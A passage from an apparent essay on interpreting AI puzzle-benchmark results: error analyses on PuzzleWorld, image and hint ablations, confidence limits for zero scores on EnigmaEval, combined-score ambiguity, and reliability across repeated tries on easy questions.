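Li and colleagues examined 30 of o3's wrong answers on PuzzleWorld and identified the step responsible for each. In 16 of them (53%), that step involved spatial reasoning or sketching. With only 30 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 70%. About 12% of the steps in the whole benchmark produce something visual, so visual steps seem to cause far more than their share of failures, although the two categories aren't quite the same.

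One puzzle had four interlocking loops arranged like a clover. The model solved the word clues but lost the layout when it turned the picture into text, so it got the wrong answer. A person who understood the puzzle but had no pencil might have failed in the same way.

Typing out text-only puzzles made little difference to o3's results, so misreading the words was probably not its main problem. On one puzzle, though, o3 solved the clues from the image but couldn't match some added letters to the italicised words, and made up an answer that loosely fitted the flavour text. It solved the puzzle when given the typed text.

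Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model that Li and colleagues tested, solved 20.3% of the puzzles with text and 14.7% of those with pictures, compared with 15.2% and 9.0% for o3, an older model released in 2025. The gap between text and picture scores was nearly as large for Gemini 3 Pro as for o3 (5.6 and 6.2 percentage points), but it was smaller relative to Gemini 3 Pro's higher scores.

Sharma and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, using 100 puzzles from Puzzling-Bench that came with images. They ran each puzzle with its image and again without it:

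| Model | Score with image | Score without image | Drop on puzzles completed both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 64.5% | 28.1% | 34.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 23.5 points |

The drops show that the images contain information the models need and can often use, but not how many of the remaining failures came from misreading an image rather than misunderstanding the puzzle. GPT-6.1, for example, still failed about a third of the puzzles when it was given the images. Researchers could investigate this by having a person describe each image in words. If a model then solved puzzles it had failed before, it had probably misread the images, provided the descriptions didn't reveal the idea behind the solution.

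Hints provide evidence about another kind of failure, which is missing an idea. Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 on 38 text puzzles with and without hints from the people who posted the puzzles. It solved 55% with the hints and 45% without. Of the 17 puzzles with the most hints, it solved 11 with the hints and 7 without. A model that fails without a hint but succeeds with one can evidently carry out the rest of the solution, so it failed because it missed an idea. Finding the idea is a large part of open-ended reasoning, so failing to find it supports the fourth premise much better than misreading a picture does.

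*Witness* (2026) applies the same approach to interactive puzzles with hidden rules. The best of 18 models, Claude Fable 5, solved 414 of 1,700 levels in the main test. The researchers also told models the true rules on a separate set of games, to measure how much of the difficulty came from discovering them. The designers of a hunt benchmark could similarly tell the model that each answer in "Count on Them" contains a number and see whether it then reached MAST.

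Sometimes a failure shows that a model lacks an ability. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models, released from 2022 to early 2026, on 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Models from before late 2024 solved almost none, o3 solved 3.0%, and scores rose rapidly from about November 2025. The paper concludes that the ability was new rather than already present in older models. This is a reasonable reading, since dozens of models followed the same pattern. But the near-zero scores applied only to particular models and were out of date within about a year.

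A low score can also come from the harness. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two harness settings.

### Reading a zero and a combined score

A model that scores zero may still be able to solve some puzzles of that kind. Eleven of the twelve models that Scale Labs first tested on EnigmaEval's 235 hard puzzles solved none of them. A model with a true success rate of *p* on such puzzles would have a (1 − *p*)²³⁵ chance of solving none. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1.3%, so the result is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 1.3%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/*n* after *n* tries with no successes.

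A model that solved 1.3% of puzzles would solve about three in a Mystery Hunt the size of the 2026 event. These scores of zero therefore mean that a model could not make much progress in the hunt on its own, but it might occasionally solve a puzzle for a team.

Scale Labs ran each model three times, for 705 attempts per model. If those attempts were independent, the upper limit on the true success rate of a model that scored zero would fall from 1.3% to 0.4%. But a model that fails a puzzle once will probably fail it again, so 1.3% is the safer limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model to score above zero, averaged 0.14%, or one correct answer in 705 attempts. This is no evidence that it was better than the other eleven models.

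Combined scores are even easier to misread. EnigmaEval's is about 0.8 times the normal score plus 0.2 times the hard score, so Claude Fable 5's 39.28% is compatible with all of these results:

| Score on hard puzzles | Score on normal puzzles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 49.1% |
| 10% | 46.6% |
| 20% | 44.1% |
| 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 100% | 24.1% |

The case in the last row is very unlikely, but the combined score can't rule it out. The published 2.8-point margin of error doesn't help, because it doesn't show which kind of puzzle the model solved.

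The first row has a precedent. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 had a combined score of 5.65%, all of it from normal puzzles.

The early 2025 results are the latest hard-puzzle scores that Scale Labs has published separately. In July 2026, Epoch AI's description of the benchmark still said that frontier models "still score near zero" on the hard set, but it gave no figure and referred to the older version with 1,184 puzzles, so it may not reflect the newest models. GPT-5.2 Pro's two solves after the 2026 Mystery Hunt suggest that the best models can now solve some puzzles of this kind, although two hand-picked puzzles can't establish a rate. EnigmaEval has been open since July 2026, so anyone can run a model on it and report the hard-puzzle scores separately.

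### Hard questions and easy ones

People who can solve very hard problems can usually solve easy ones too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same is true of AI, using 544 questions that most people find simple. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families of four similar versions. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question and used those runs to calculate the chance that a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. This is a much stricter standard than accuracy. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, its accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct is 5/15, or 33%.

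| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five rows show the five best models, which averaged 86% on the stricter standard. GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of 41 unpublished problems in FrontierMath's top tier, but it did not get a perfect score on about one in six families of easy questions. Very hard problems test the upper limit of what a model can do, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it does simpler things reliably.

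Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains top models' failures on these questions, because the models got at least one of the 16 attempts right in nearly every family. That is a very low bar, since a model that always solved three versions and never solved the fourth would easily clear it. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter standard came from questions a model got wrong every time, which look more like blind spots than lapses. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were of this kind, as it got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times.

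Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly because they misjudged positions or miscounted objects. More reasoning didn't help much with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the stricter standard fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Perception therefore limits even models much newer than o3, and failing a picture-heavy hunt puzzle is still poor evidence of weak reasoning.

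In another 8% of wrong answers, models answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. Some gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed its key condition. These models would have got the original riddle right, and nobody could have told from their answers whether they had reasoned.

Models tended to do better on the types of question that people found harder, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on vision, while the models did the reverse. But Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which would favour questions on which models are unusually weak. This filter also means the scores probably understate how reliable models are on everyday questions.

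The results also don't show that models are less reliable than people. In the human test, four people each tried one version from every family once, and 90.8% of their answers were right, below the best models' single-try scores. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because someone who understands a question tends to keep getting it right, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test this.

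A model that scores 40% on hard puzzles may likewise solve the same 40% every time, or it may have a 40% chance of solving each one. In three runs, the first kind of model would solve 40% of the puzzles all three times, and the second about 6%. Scale Labs already had three runs of every model in early 2025, so it could have reported how many puzzles each model solved every time without more runs.
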